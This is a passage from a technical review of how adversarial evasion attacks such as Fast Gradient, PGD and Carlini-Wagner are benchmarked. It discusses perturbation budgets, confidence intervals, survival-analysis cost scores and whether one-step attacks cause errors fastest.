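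Attacks look alike once ε is large. Suppose that the smallest change that a ten-step attack needs varies evenly across images from 0 to 4 pixel levels (out of 255), and that a single step always needs 1.5 times as much. The two success rates are then:

| Budget in pixel levels | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 100% |

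Testing only at 8 levels would make the attacks look equally effective, although the one-step attack needs 50% more change than the ten-step attack on every image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a way to reduce the curve to one number, the area under the plot of accuracy against ε. A smaller area means a more effective attack. If the model classifies every image correctly before the attack, this area equals the average change the attack needs, which here is 3 levels for the one-step attack and 2 for the ten-step attack.

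Errors at very large budgets are also less informative. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise with an L∞ size of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues compared two networks trained with different kinds of adversarial training. One was more accurate under attack at ε = 0.05 and the other at ε = 0.15, so testing at only one of these values would have been misleading. They also plot accuracy against the number of steps or model queries. If two models both fall to zero accuracy, the one that takes 100 steps to do so is more resistant than the one that takes ten.

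### Converting budgets into pixel levels

On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. *SORA* (2026) uses this budget for most of its data, citing the similar values used in all previous work. It reduces the budget to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue to keep the changes imperceptible.

Meyers and colleagues instead measure ε in standard deviations and test nine values from 0.001 to 1. Comparing these with 8/255 requires the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixels, which *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) lists as 0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 gives 63, 62 and 67 pixel levels, or about 64 on average.

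| ε in standard deviations | Pixel levels | Multiple of the usual 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 64 | 8 |

The usual budget is therefore about 0.125 standard deviations. Five of the nine budgets that Meyers and colleagues tested are larger than that. The top two, 0.8 and 1, reach or pass the 51 levels at which, according to Carlini and colleagues, noise makes most of these images unrecognisable. An average over all nine budgets combines changes too small to see with changes that leave most images unrecognisable.

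This conversion holds only for the L∞ norm. Meyers and colleagues ran Fast Gradient under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms with the same list of ε values. Under L2, ε = 1 is a total length of 64 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so spreading this evenly would change each by only 1.2 levels. Dong and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a length of 255 levels. The same ε = 1 is therefore eight times the usual budget under L∞ but a quarter of Dong and colleagues' budget under L2. Under L1 it is smaller still, because changing one colour value of one pixel by 64 levels uses the whole budget.

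### How many inputs a test needs

A success rate measured on 100 inputs is an estimate of what the attack would achieve on other inputs of the same kind. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an attack succeeds on 95 of 100 samples, the standard error of its success rate is 2.2 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 90.7% to 99.3%.

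That interval is too optimistic for a sample of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 inputs, these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails completely when every attempt succeeds, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

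[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If an attack succeeds on 95 of 100 inputs, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 89% to 98%. If it succeeds on all 100, the interval is 96% to 100%, so the attack could still fail on one input in thirty over a larger sample.

If an attack succeeds on 9,500 of 10,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 94.6% to 95.4%. Making an estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many inputs. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, whereas Meyers and colleagues evaluated each attack on 100 images from each of ten random splits of the data.

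Whether 100 inputs are enough depends on the size of the difference between the attacks. In the opening example, the interval for the single-step attack's success rate is 71% to 87%. If the timing is exact, that attack causes between about 710 and 870 errors per second, while the ten-step attack causes between 89 and 98. These ranges are too far apart for sampling error to reverse their order.

Attacks often have similar success rates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of 97%, 96%, 93% and 92% for four attacks on the language model GPT-5, each tested on 100 inputs. The confidence interval for the highest rate, 91.5% to 99.0%, contains the other three rates, so there is little reason to prefer any of the attacks.

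Running an attack again on the same inputs doesn't make the sample larger. *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on a system for attacking deepfake detectors, ran each method with three random seeds but took a majority vote for each image, so that its intervals would reflect the number of images and not three times that number. None of these intervals cover differences between models. They describe how the attack would do on new inputs to the same trained network, and a network trained again from a different random start may be easier or harder to fool.

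### Comparing attacks on the same inputs

When two attacks run on the same inputs, their results are usually related, since some inputs lie close to a class boundary and almost any attack will fool them. Treating the results as two separate samples wastes this information. The variance of the difference between success rates A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive if the attacks tend to succeed on the same inputs. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free", because it requires no extra data.

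Suppose one step fools 90 of 100 inputs and ten steps fool 96. Treated as separate samples, the difference of 6 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 13, so it could be zero. A paired analysis looks at each input. Two very different patterns are compatible with the same totals:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 90 | 86 |
| Only one step succeeds | 0 | 4 |
| Only ten steps succeed | 6 | 10 |
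| Neither succeeds | 4 | 0 |
| p-value, exact McNemar test | 0.03 | 0.18 |

*ARMOR++* uses the McNemar test, which ignores the inputs on which the attacks agree. If the attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of six disagreements all favouring the same attack would then be about 1 in 32, so a result of six out of six for ten steps is unlikely to be luck. Ten out of fourteen would not be unusual. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the totals, 90 and 96.

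In pattern A, the single-step attack is faster but succeeds on no inputs that the ten-step attack misses. In pattern B, the two attacks together cause errors on all 100 inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds on it, because this comes closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. They also advise checking that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones. If a single step succeeds on inputs where ten steps fail, a badly chosen step size is a likely reason.

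### A test with a random-noise control

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions in a test on network traffic. Three models classify rows of measurements as benign traffic or network attacks. Two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labelled examples with each query and need no further training. The third, XGBoost, is a conventional classifier made of many decision trees.

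The evasion attack was a 50-step version of PGD, not Fast Gradient. Nassiri and colleagues computed it on a surrogate, a small neural network trained to imitate the victim model's output probabilities, and then applied the altered rows to the victim. The two models' predictions matched on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. Each run used 1,000 test rows, and they attacked only rows that the victim had classified correctly. They tested five L∞ budgets, from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations, and repeated every configuration with five random seeds.

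Their most useful addition is a random-noise control. At each budget, they also changed every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε, then subtracted the share of rows the model misclassified under this noise from the share it misclassified under the attack. Leaving out rows that the model already gets wrong removes errors that need no change, and subtracting the noise result also removes errors that almost any change of that size would cause.

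| Model | CIC-IDS2017 data | N-BaIoT data |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | Largest gap 38.0 points, at ε = 0.20 | Largest gap 54.3 points, at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 points at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 points at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | Largest gap 38.5 points, at ε = 0.30 | Largest gap 52.0 points, at ε = 0.10 |

The TabICL results show why testing at a single perturbation budget is not enough. On the first dataset, the attack had a large advantage over noise at the smallest budget and almost none at the largest, while on the second the pattern was reversed. At ε = 0.50 on the first dataset, the attack fooled TabICL often, but noise did so nearly as often, so the attack would have looked strong without the noise control.

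The gap can be small even when the attack works well, because if noise fools 95% of the rows, no attack can beat it by more than 5 points. The control also uses less of the perturbation budget than the attack can. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε moves each feature by only ε/2 on average, while the attack can move every feature by the full ε. Noise that moved every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would be a stricter comparison and might narrow the gaps.

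Sampling error is a minor concern for most of these results. On the second dataset at ε = 0.50, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of rows, and noise fooled it on 26.1%. With about 1,000 rows, each figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points even in a single run. A larger concern is that the altered rows may not be possible in real network traffic. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and did not require the result to be valid traffic. They acknowledge that the largest budgets may be unrealistic for some features.

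They measured evasion, not speed, but their set-up shows how much the computation spent training a surrogate can matter. The surrogate needed 60 passes through its training data before the first attack. If that data had 2,000 rows, training took about 120,000 gradient computations. Attacking 1,000 rows would take another 1,000 with one step or 50,000 with fifty. Including training, the fifty-step attack would take only 1.4 times as much computation as the one-step attack. To cause more errors per second, the one-step attack would therefore have to reach 71% of the fifty-step attack's success rate, rather than the 2% it would need if training were excluded.

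## Timed benchmarks and the claim that Fast Gradient ranks first

The claim that Fast Gradient is consistently the most effective way to cause many errors quickly comes from one sentence in the cost-aware paper, which Meyers and colleagues posted online in September 2024. They ran only Fast Gradient for that paper, so the evidence for this ranking has to be in the two earlier studies they cite, both from their own group at Umeå.

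One of the two studies is the 2023 survey *Safety-critical computer vision*. The reference list that Meyers reprints in his thesis gives the other's title as "A systematic approach to robustness modelling", accepted for a machine learning conference. This appears to be an earlier title for TRASHFIRE, which has the same four authors and came out at the same conference. Neither study reports that Fast Gradient ranked first.

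### Errors and times in the cited studies

For the survey, Meyers and colleagues attacked a small network that classifies MNIST digits and a larger one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The larger one was a version of ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers. They trained each network for 20 passes through the data, with and without a range of defences, and ran eight attacks on the same 100 images. The attacks were Fast Gradient, the six others described earlier, and Adversarial Patch, which computes a single patch that causes errors when pasted onto almost any image.

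Meyers and colleagues found that DeepFool, HopSkipJump and Adversarial Patch reduced accuracy most often. Fast Gradient, PGD and Carlini-Wagner were less effective but still fooled the networks on a significant share of images. All the attacks except Fast Gradient and PGD are also listed as fooling the networks more than half the time. When introducing Fast Gradient, Meyers and colleagues had warned that it "may not be as successful as other methods".

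Meyers and colleagues call Fast Gradient the fastest of the gradient-based attacks, but the attack they single out for speed is Adversarial Patch. It needed only a few milliseconds per error, while they describe most of the other attacks as taking seconds. Attacks on CIFAR-10 took between a few milliseconds and ten seconds per image, with an average of about half a second.

The patch is fast because the attacker computes it only once. If computing it takes F seconds, pasting it onto an image and classifying the result takes p seconds, and it fools a share s of n images, then

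errors per second = s · n / (F + n · p)

As n grows, this approaches s/p, although one passage of the survey gives the limit as infinity and another gives it as zero. Fast Gradient computes a new gradient for every image, so with enough images it causes errors more slowly than a patch that succeeds equally often. The comparison is hardly fair, though, because the patches could change each pixel without limit and covered anywhere from 3% of the image to all of it, which amounts to replacing the image.

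The perturbation limit on the other attacks is unclear. Meyers and colleagues describe it as one byte, but one byte can hold every pixel value from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of that size would not restrict the attacks. They also report ten iterations in one place and a hundred in another, a difference that could change an iterative attack's running time tenfold.

The survey's closest support for the claim is its suggestion that Fast Gradient and PGD, with well-chosen step sizes, might be "good enough" for estimating how fast an attacker can cause failures. That is a reason to use attacks that need little compute, but it does not rank Fast Gradient above the others.

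In TRASHFIRE, Meyers and colleagues tested more networks with fewer attacks. They trained five ResNets, with between 18 and about 150 layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is a collection of photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They dropped Carlini-Wagner and Adversarial Patch, which left six attacks, and stopped the iterative ones after ten iterations. They ran Fast Gradient and PGD at the nine values of ε described earlier, which go up to 1 standard deviation. They also varied the learning rate, training length and defence, which brought the total to tens of thousands of experiments. They left out adversarial training because it takes so long.

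According to the preprint, the attacks were "more or less equally effective" when judged by accuracy. Even against the best-tuned networks, most attacks succeeded on about 75% of images. The published version, which Meyers reprints, leaves out this comparison. Both versions report that every configuration did extremely badly against Fast Gradient and PGD, but on a cost measure that depends on running time. That result also groups the two attacks together, so it doesn't show that Fast Gradient's one step did better than PGD's ten.

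### From attack times to survival times

The cost measure comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machine parts last. Here an input "survives" until the attack makes the classifier get it wrong, and T is the time this takes. The hazard is the rate at which inputs that have survived until time t then fail:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0

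Adding up the hazard over time gives the share of inputs that survive beyond t:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The expected survival time is the area under this curve. Meyers and colleagues compute the area up to the longest time in their data.

If the hazard is constant at 60 failures per second, then S(t) = exp(−60t), so 55% of inputs survive for 10 milliseconds and 30% survive for 20. The expected survival time is 1/60 of a second, or about 17 milliseconds.

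An accelerated failure time model describes how this curve stretches or shrinks under different conditions:

S(t) = S₀(t / φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is a baseline curve, and φ is the acceleration factor. The x values describe the experiment, such as ε, the number of layers or the time the network takes to make a prediction. Statistical software finds the coefficients θ that make the observed results most likely. If φ = 2, failures take twice as long, so as many inputs survive for 20 milliseconds as survived for 10 under the baseline. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the survival time for each unit increase in x, and −0.69 halves it. A positive coefficient means longer survival, both under this formula and in the caption to Meyers and colleagues' plot, although at one point they describe it as an increase in risk.

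They do not time the failure of each input, but combine the average attack time per input with the number of failures, which they get from the adversarial accuracy. Suppose an attack takes 10 milliseconds per input and the network gets 60 of 100 inputs wrong. That is 60 failures in one second of attack time. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of failures divided by the total time, which is simply the failure rate. Ignoring the cut-off at the longest observed time, the expected survival time is then

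E[T] = t / s

where t is the attack time per input and s is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong. Meyers and colleagues also fitted more flexible curves, and preferred the Weibull model, in which the hazard can rise or fall over time. The simple formula still shows what drives the results.

Fast Gradient takes the same time at every ε, so a larger budget can shorten survival only by raising s. A slower network raises t, so it survives longer even if it is just as easy to fool. Doubling t has the same effect as halving s. Once an attack succeeds on nearly every input, s can barely rise, and any remaining differences in survival time come from t.

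The fitted models are consistent with this. In TRASHFIRE, deeper networks survived longer mainly because they took longer to make predictions, and depth itself added little. In the cost-aware paper, prediction time affected survival about as strongly as ε did, while training time and the number of passes through the data had no noticeable effect. An attacker has to run the network to attack it, so a slow network delays every attack of this kind without giving more reliable answers.

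The models fitted the data well. Concordance measures how well a model predicts which cases survive longer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The Weibull model scored 0.92 in TRASHFIRE and 0.84 in the cost-aware paper. These scores are less impressive than they would be in medicine, because the survival time is based on the attack time, and one of the predictors is the time for a forward pass, which every attack includes.

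Survival analysis also suits a single-step attack poorly because it assumes that an input that has survived so far may still fail later. In the example with 60 failures per second, the constant-hazard model predicts that 70% of inputs will have failed after 20 milliseconds. But Fast Gradient finishes after 10 milliseconds, and running it again at the same ε would leave the same 40 inputs classified correctly. Those inputs never fail, so a finite expected survival time overstates the attack's capability. The assumption is more reasonable for PGD, which may succeed if it runs longer.

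### Training time against attack time

The cost measure in TRASHFIRE, called the TRASH score, compares the developer's time with the attacker's:

TRASH score = (training time per training example) / E[T]

Meyers and colleagues call a network broken if the score is well above 1, because the attacker then needs less time to cause an error than the developer took to train on one example. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where "broken" usually means that an attack is feasible in a fairly short time.

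Suppose a developer trains a network for an hour on 48,000 images, or 0.075 seconds per image. With the expected survival time of 17 milliseconds from the example above, the score is 4.5. A processor that ran everything twice as fast would halve both times and leave the score unchanged. The score has this advantage over the failure rate, which would double.

The score is less informative about how easily an attacker can fool the network, because a fast attack that usually fails can score above 1, and so count as breaking the network, when a slower attack that always succeeds does not. Under a constant hazard, the score equals s, the fraction of inputs fooled, times the training time per example, divided by the attack time per input. An attack that takes 10 milliseconds per input scores above 1 once it fools more than 13.3% of inputs. A ten-step attack that takes 100 milliseconds would score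 only 0.75 even if it fooled every input.

Training for longer also raises the score unless it makes the network harder to fool. The threshold of 1 compares time the developer spends once with time the attacker spends on each error. At 60 errors per second, the attacker would have to cause 216,000 errors to match one hour of training. Meyers and colleagues make a similar point, that training needs many thousands of examples while an attack can succeed with a hundred.

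The score is also too coarse to separate Fast Gradient from PGD. TRASHFIRE plots it on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10 million, a range of nine powers of ten. If the two attacks fool equally many inputs and one takes ten times as long, their scores differ by only a factor of ten. Scores vary far more than that between networks with different settings.

### Nine thousand runs of one attack

For the cost-aware paper, Meyers and his co-authors used a single network design and compared three Nvidia graphics processors: the V100, the older P100 and the cheaper L4. They ran 1,000 trials on each processor with each of the three datasets used in TRASHFIRE, for a total of 9,000. The whole project had a budget of 1,000 dollars.

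In each trial they trained a network, then ran Fast Gradient on 100 images at a randomly chosen ε. They picked the training settings at random for the first 128 trials. After that, a search algorithm looked for settings that gave short training times and high accuracy with and without the attack. The paper gives the range of ε as "0 < ε ≤ 0", an obvious misprint, so readers cannot tell how large the changes to the images were.

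Attacking an image took slightly less time, on average, than training on one. The choice of processor changed survival time by at most about 20%. Networks on the L4 survived longest, although the L4 rented for $0.81 an hour and the V100 for $2.55. Meyers and his co-authors conclude that the cheaper processor gives more robust networks. But they describe using feature squeezing, a defence that reduces the number of bits in each input, only for the L4, so the defence could account for some of the difference. They also acknowledge that they tested only one attack, to save time and money, and that Fast Gradient "is not guaranteed to find failures as quickly as possible".

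### Accuracy at chance level

On all three datasets, adversarial accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, or one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. Meyers and his co-authors take this to show how effective the attack is.

Fast Gradient uses the correct label to push the network away from the correct answer, so a fully successful attack would reduce accuracy to zero. In the first experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a ten-class softmax classifier to 0.1%. Accuracy at chance level suggests instead that the network's answers had stopped depending on the image. For example, a network that answers "3" to every image gets 10% of digits right if all ten digits are equally common.

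Very large steps can turn every image into similar-looking noise that the network assigns to one class. The images that really belong to that class then count as correctly classified. A smaller change might have caused errors on them too, but Fast Gradient always takes the full step.

Bad training can also produce an accuracy of 10% without an attack. The trials used learning rates of up to 1, batches of between 1 and 100,000 images, and as little as one pass through the data. Some of these combinations could easily produce a network that gives the same answer for every image. Such a network has an accuracy of 10% before the attack, and keeps it if the attack cannot change that answer. The search may have favoured these networks, since they can be quick to train and still get 10% right under attack, while a well-trained network might get nothing right.

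Accuracy can also stay above zero because the attack corrects some of the classifier's mistakes. Meyers and his co-authors count an attack as successful if it changes the prediction, so turning a wrong answer into the right one is a success even though it raises accuracy.

An attack that causes errors on 90 of 100 digits, rather than all 100, causes a tenth fewer errors per second if it takes the same time, and a small saving in time would make up for that. The ten missing errors are a serious gap for someone who wants to know which images an attacker could make the network misclassify, because those ten images would look safe.

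### What produces the ranking

If the attacks in TRASHFIRE reduced accuracy by about the same amount, ranking them by errors per second is almost the same as ranking them by speed. Fast Gradient should then come near the top, and by the earlier break-even rule it is nearly certain to beat ten-step PGD if fixed overheads are small. The benchmarks therefore add little to what we could predict from this reasoning.

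The equal accuracies partly reflect the choice of budgets, since most of the values of ε exceed the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 and attacks give similar results once the changes are large. The attacks also had different budgets. The threshold attack had settings of up to 256 pixel levels, more than the full range of a pixel, and the pixel attack could change up to 256 pixels. For DeepFool, Meyers and colleagues varied the number of classes it considered, which isn't a budget. They then rescaled each attack's strength setting to run from 0 to 1. The fitted model includes a separate term for each attack, but this cannot show which attack would be most effective if all had the same budget.

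PGD may also have been weaker than it should have been. Meyers and colleagues report that it took ten steps but don't give the step size. If each step were 0.05, PGD could move a feature by at most 0.5, half of the largest budget, while Fast Gradient would use all of it. Carlini and colleagues advise suspecting an iterative attack's settings when it does no better than a single-step attack. The limit of ten iterations also weakens HopSkipJump and the evolutionary searches, which rely on many trials to find an error. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge in the survey that DeepFool and HopSkipJump could have been more effective with more computation.

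The timings depend on the software as well as the attacks. For TRASHFIRE and the cost-aware paper, the group ran its attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library from IBM. If a library runs one attack on a whole batch of images and another on one image at a time, the second will look slower, even if a better program could run both in batches.

The timing method may have favoured some attacks. In the survey and in TRASHFIRE, the group measured process time, which counts only the time a program keeps the computer's main processor busy. The networks ran on a graphics processor, and process time excludes any period when the main processor is idle while waiting for it. An evolutionary search does much of its work on the main processor, so a larger share of its running time could be counted than for an attack that mostly computes gradients.

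Overhead probably took up much of the time the group recorded for Fast Gradient. In the cost-aware paper, the plots' scales run to a few hundredths of a second per image for the attack and a few ten-thousandths for a prediction, but computing a gradient and doing a final check should take only about as long as three or four predictions. Meyers and his co-authors note that small batches of attacked images have more overhead per image. Overhead this large reduces the advantage of taking only one step.

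### Whether slower attacks do better

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) also studied attack time in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*. They ran PGD on support vector machines, some with flat boundaries between classes and others with curved ones, using many combinations of step size, batch size, number of iterations and maximum distance. The attacker had 100 inputs, could change each feature by up to one standard deviation, and tried to make the classifier give wrong answers with more than 99% confidence.

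The benchmarks showed no general relationship between how long an attack took and how well it worked. The total distance and the size of each step mattered more.

A slower attack on a linear classifier can be weaker because its steps are too small. Suppose each feature may move by at most 1. The gradient of the classifier's score is the same everywhere, so repeated steps all go in the same direction until they reach that limit. Ten steps of 0.1 reach it, but a hundred steps of 0.001 take ten times as long and move the feature by only 0.1. A single step of 1 would do as well as the ten steps of 0.1.

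This result somewhat supports using an attack that takes little compute on simple models, but Meyers and colleagues did not compare Fast Gradient with PGD. It also does not show whether extra steps help once the other settings are good. If a study mixes good and bad step sizes, the bad ones can hide a real benefit from more steps.

### Successful attacks per second

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim most directly, because it reports how many successful attacks each method produces per second. The paper tests ordinary Fast Gradient and PGD on three openly available language models, along with versions that replace the gradient with a prediction that is much faster to compute.

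Each cell below gives the success rate, then the number of successes per second. Figures marked "about" are the success rate multiplied by the number of inputs the attack processed per second.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one sign step) | 12.6%, 0.65 | 24.5%, about 1.5 | 18.6%, 1.37 |
| FGM (one step without the sign) | 9.7%, 0.50 | 6.1%, about 0.37 | 10.0%, 0.74 |
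| PGD, 2 steps | 16.5%, 0.42 | 31.0%, about 1.0 | 39.3%, 1.44 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 32.4%, 0.33 | 59.9%, 0.76 | 41.4%, 0.61 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 35.6%, 0.18 | 72.1%, about 0.43 | 49.3%, 0.36 |
| FGSM with a predicted gradient | 6.8%, 4.11 | 11.6%, 8.49 | 15.4%, 7.28 |

Ten-step PGD had the highest success rate on all three models and fooled them on two to three times as many inputs as FGSM did. Among attacks that compute the real gradient, FGSM produced the most successes per second on the two Qwen models. Ranking these attacks by success rate instead of successes per second would almost reverse their order.

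On Llama-2, however, two-step PGD achieved slightly more successes per second than FGSM, because it succeeded more than twice as often and took about twice as long. The 95% intervals are 1.23 to 1.65 successes per second for two-step PGD and 1.05 to 1.72 for FGSM, so FGSM could easily be the faster of the two. Even on Qwen3 the intervals overlap slightly, at 0.47 to 0.85 for FGSM and 0.31 to 0.53 for two-step PGD. FGSM's lead over five-step and ten-step PGD is much clearer.

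The version without the sign function did worse. On Qwen2.5, its estimated rate was below that of all three PGD attacks, including the one with ten steps. It succeeded only 6.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for ten-step PGD, and its speed did not make up for the difference. One step therefore does not always cause errors faster than ten, although the comparison is inexact because Ciosek and colleagues limited some attacks by the L2 norm and others by the L∞ norm.

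Predicting the gradient made FGSM faster still. On Qwen3, it processed 60.5 inputs per second instead of 5.1, and its successes per second rose by 532%, although its success rate fell by almost half. On the other two models, successes per second rose about fivefold. FGSM with a real gradient is therefore not the fastest way to cause errors, even among single-step attacks.

These rates exclude the time spent training the predictor. For FGM on Qwen2.5, training took 159 to 260 seconds, and Ciosek and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to process between 1,280 and 2,113 inputs before the method saved any time. The test set had only 320 inputs, so computing the real gradients for it would have been faster overall.

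Predicted gradients were also less reliable on a second benchmark, where FGSM on Qwen2.5 succeeded on 22.0% of inputs with real gradients and 4.0% with predicted ones. If the speeds were the same as on the first benchmark, predicted gradients would still produce about twice as many successes per second, but they would miss more than four-fifths of the errors that real gradients found.

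## Benchmarks that fix the perturbation or the number of model calls

Researchers more often measure how many errors an attack causes within a perturbation budget, or how small a change it needs to cause one, than how long it takes. Fast Gradient usually does poorly on the first two measures, although other attacks sometimes do worse when they are badly configured.

### The smallest change that works

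Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They also raised an early objection to Fast Gradient, that it is designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that causes an error.

They compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For Fast Gradient, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded on each image. They also tested an iterative version, which repeats the sign step in small increments and keeps the total change within ε. Most of the attacks were targeted, and the results depend heavily on which wrong class was the target.

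Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average L∞ change on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages cover only the successful attacks.

| Images and wrong class | Fast Gradient | Iterative sign attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest class | 100%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.14 | 100%, 0.13 |
| MNIST, average case | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest class | 0% | 100%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.23 |
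| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 99%, 0.015 | 100%, 0.0078 | 100%, 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, average case | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 1%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.023 | 100%, 0.019 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.004 |
| ImageNet, average case | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.006 |
| ImageNet, least likely class | 0% | 98%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.01 |

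Fast Gradient almost never reached the hardest classes, whatever the value of ε. It moves each image in a single direction, and a larger ε only moves the image further that way, so the attack fails if that path misses the target class. An iterative attack can change direction at each step.

The easiest-class rows are more relevant to an attacker who wants any error. Fast Gradient nearly always succeeded in those rows, but it changed the pixels 1.6 times as much as the iterative attack did on MNIST and 1.9 times as much on CIFAR-10.

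On ImageNet, all three attacks, including the one-step Fast Gradient attack, caused untargeted errors with an average change of 0.004. This is about 1/255, the smallest change possible in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between them.

Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact run times because they had written only some of the attacks to process many images in parallel, which changed the run time of one attack by a factor of 10 to 100. They estimated that their own attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones under the L2 and L∞ norms. They thought this would not stop an attacker, since no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

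### An allowance of 2,000 calls

*AttackBench* compares far more attacks, with 102 implementations of 20 methods taken from six software libraries and from the original researchers' code. Each implementation may call the model up to 2,000 times per image. Each forward or backward pass counts as one call, so an attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps.

When an attack has used up its allowed model calls, the software starts returning correct predictions and gradients of zero, so the attack can't make progress but its program doesn't crash. The software also records the smallest successful change found, because some programs return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

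Fast Gradient and PGD need a value of ε, so the benchmark runs them repeatedly on each image to find the smallest value that works. For the L∞ norm, it starts at one pixel level. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success, until it has one value that fails and one that works. It then narrows the gap between them by repeatedly trying the midpoint.

Suppose an attack needs ε = 5.3 pixel levels to change the classification of an image. The search tries 1, 2 and 4, which fail, then 8, which works. It then tries six more values, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and reports 5.3125. These ten runs share the 2,000 calls, which leaves PGD about 100 steps for each. The search relies on an attack that works at one ε also working at every larger ε. But Fast Gradient can overshoot, so the search may miss a smaller value that would have worked.

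The benchmark then scores each attack by its optimality:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's benign accuracy, and A is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε₀. A* is the same area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero. A score of 100% means the attack matched the smallest known change on every image.

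In an earlier example, the size of the change a ten-step attack needed was spread evenly across images between 0 and 4 pixel levels, and a single step needed 1.5 times as much on every image. If the ten-step attack is the best known and benign accuracy is 100%, then ε₀ is 4 and A* is 2. The area under the single step's accuracy curve up to ε₀ is 2.67, so its optimality is (4 − 2.67) / (4 − 2), or 67%.

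### Where Fast Gradient comes

The main results cover five CIFAR-10 networks and all 10,000 test images. The table below shows L∞ results for the AdvLib library's version of PGD and the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool.

| Network | Fast Gradient: success at any ε | Fast Gradient: optimality | PGD: optimality | DeepFool: optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.8% | 56.2% | 96.9% | 67.0% |
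| Certified defence | 99.0% | 84.1% | 94.2% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 100% | 62.1% | 97.3% | 27.0% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 97.4% | 51.8% | 81.9% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 91.7% | 60.3% | 95.9% | 59.7% |
| Average | 97.6% | 62.9% | 93.2% | 46.8% |

Fast Gradient eventually fooled the networks on almost every image, but it needed much larger changes than PGD. If the changes followed the pattern in the example above, an optimality of 62.9% would mean that Fast Gradient's changes were about 1.6 times the smallest known, which is close to what Carlini and Wagner found. A targeted form of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had the highest average, 97.6%.

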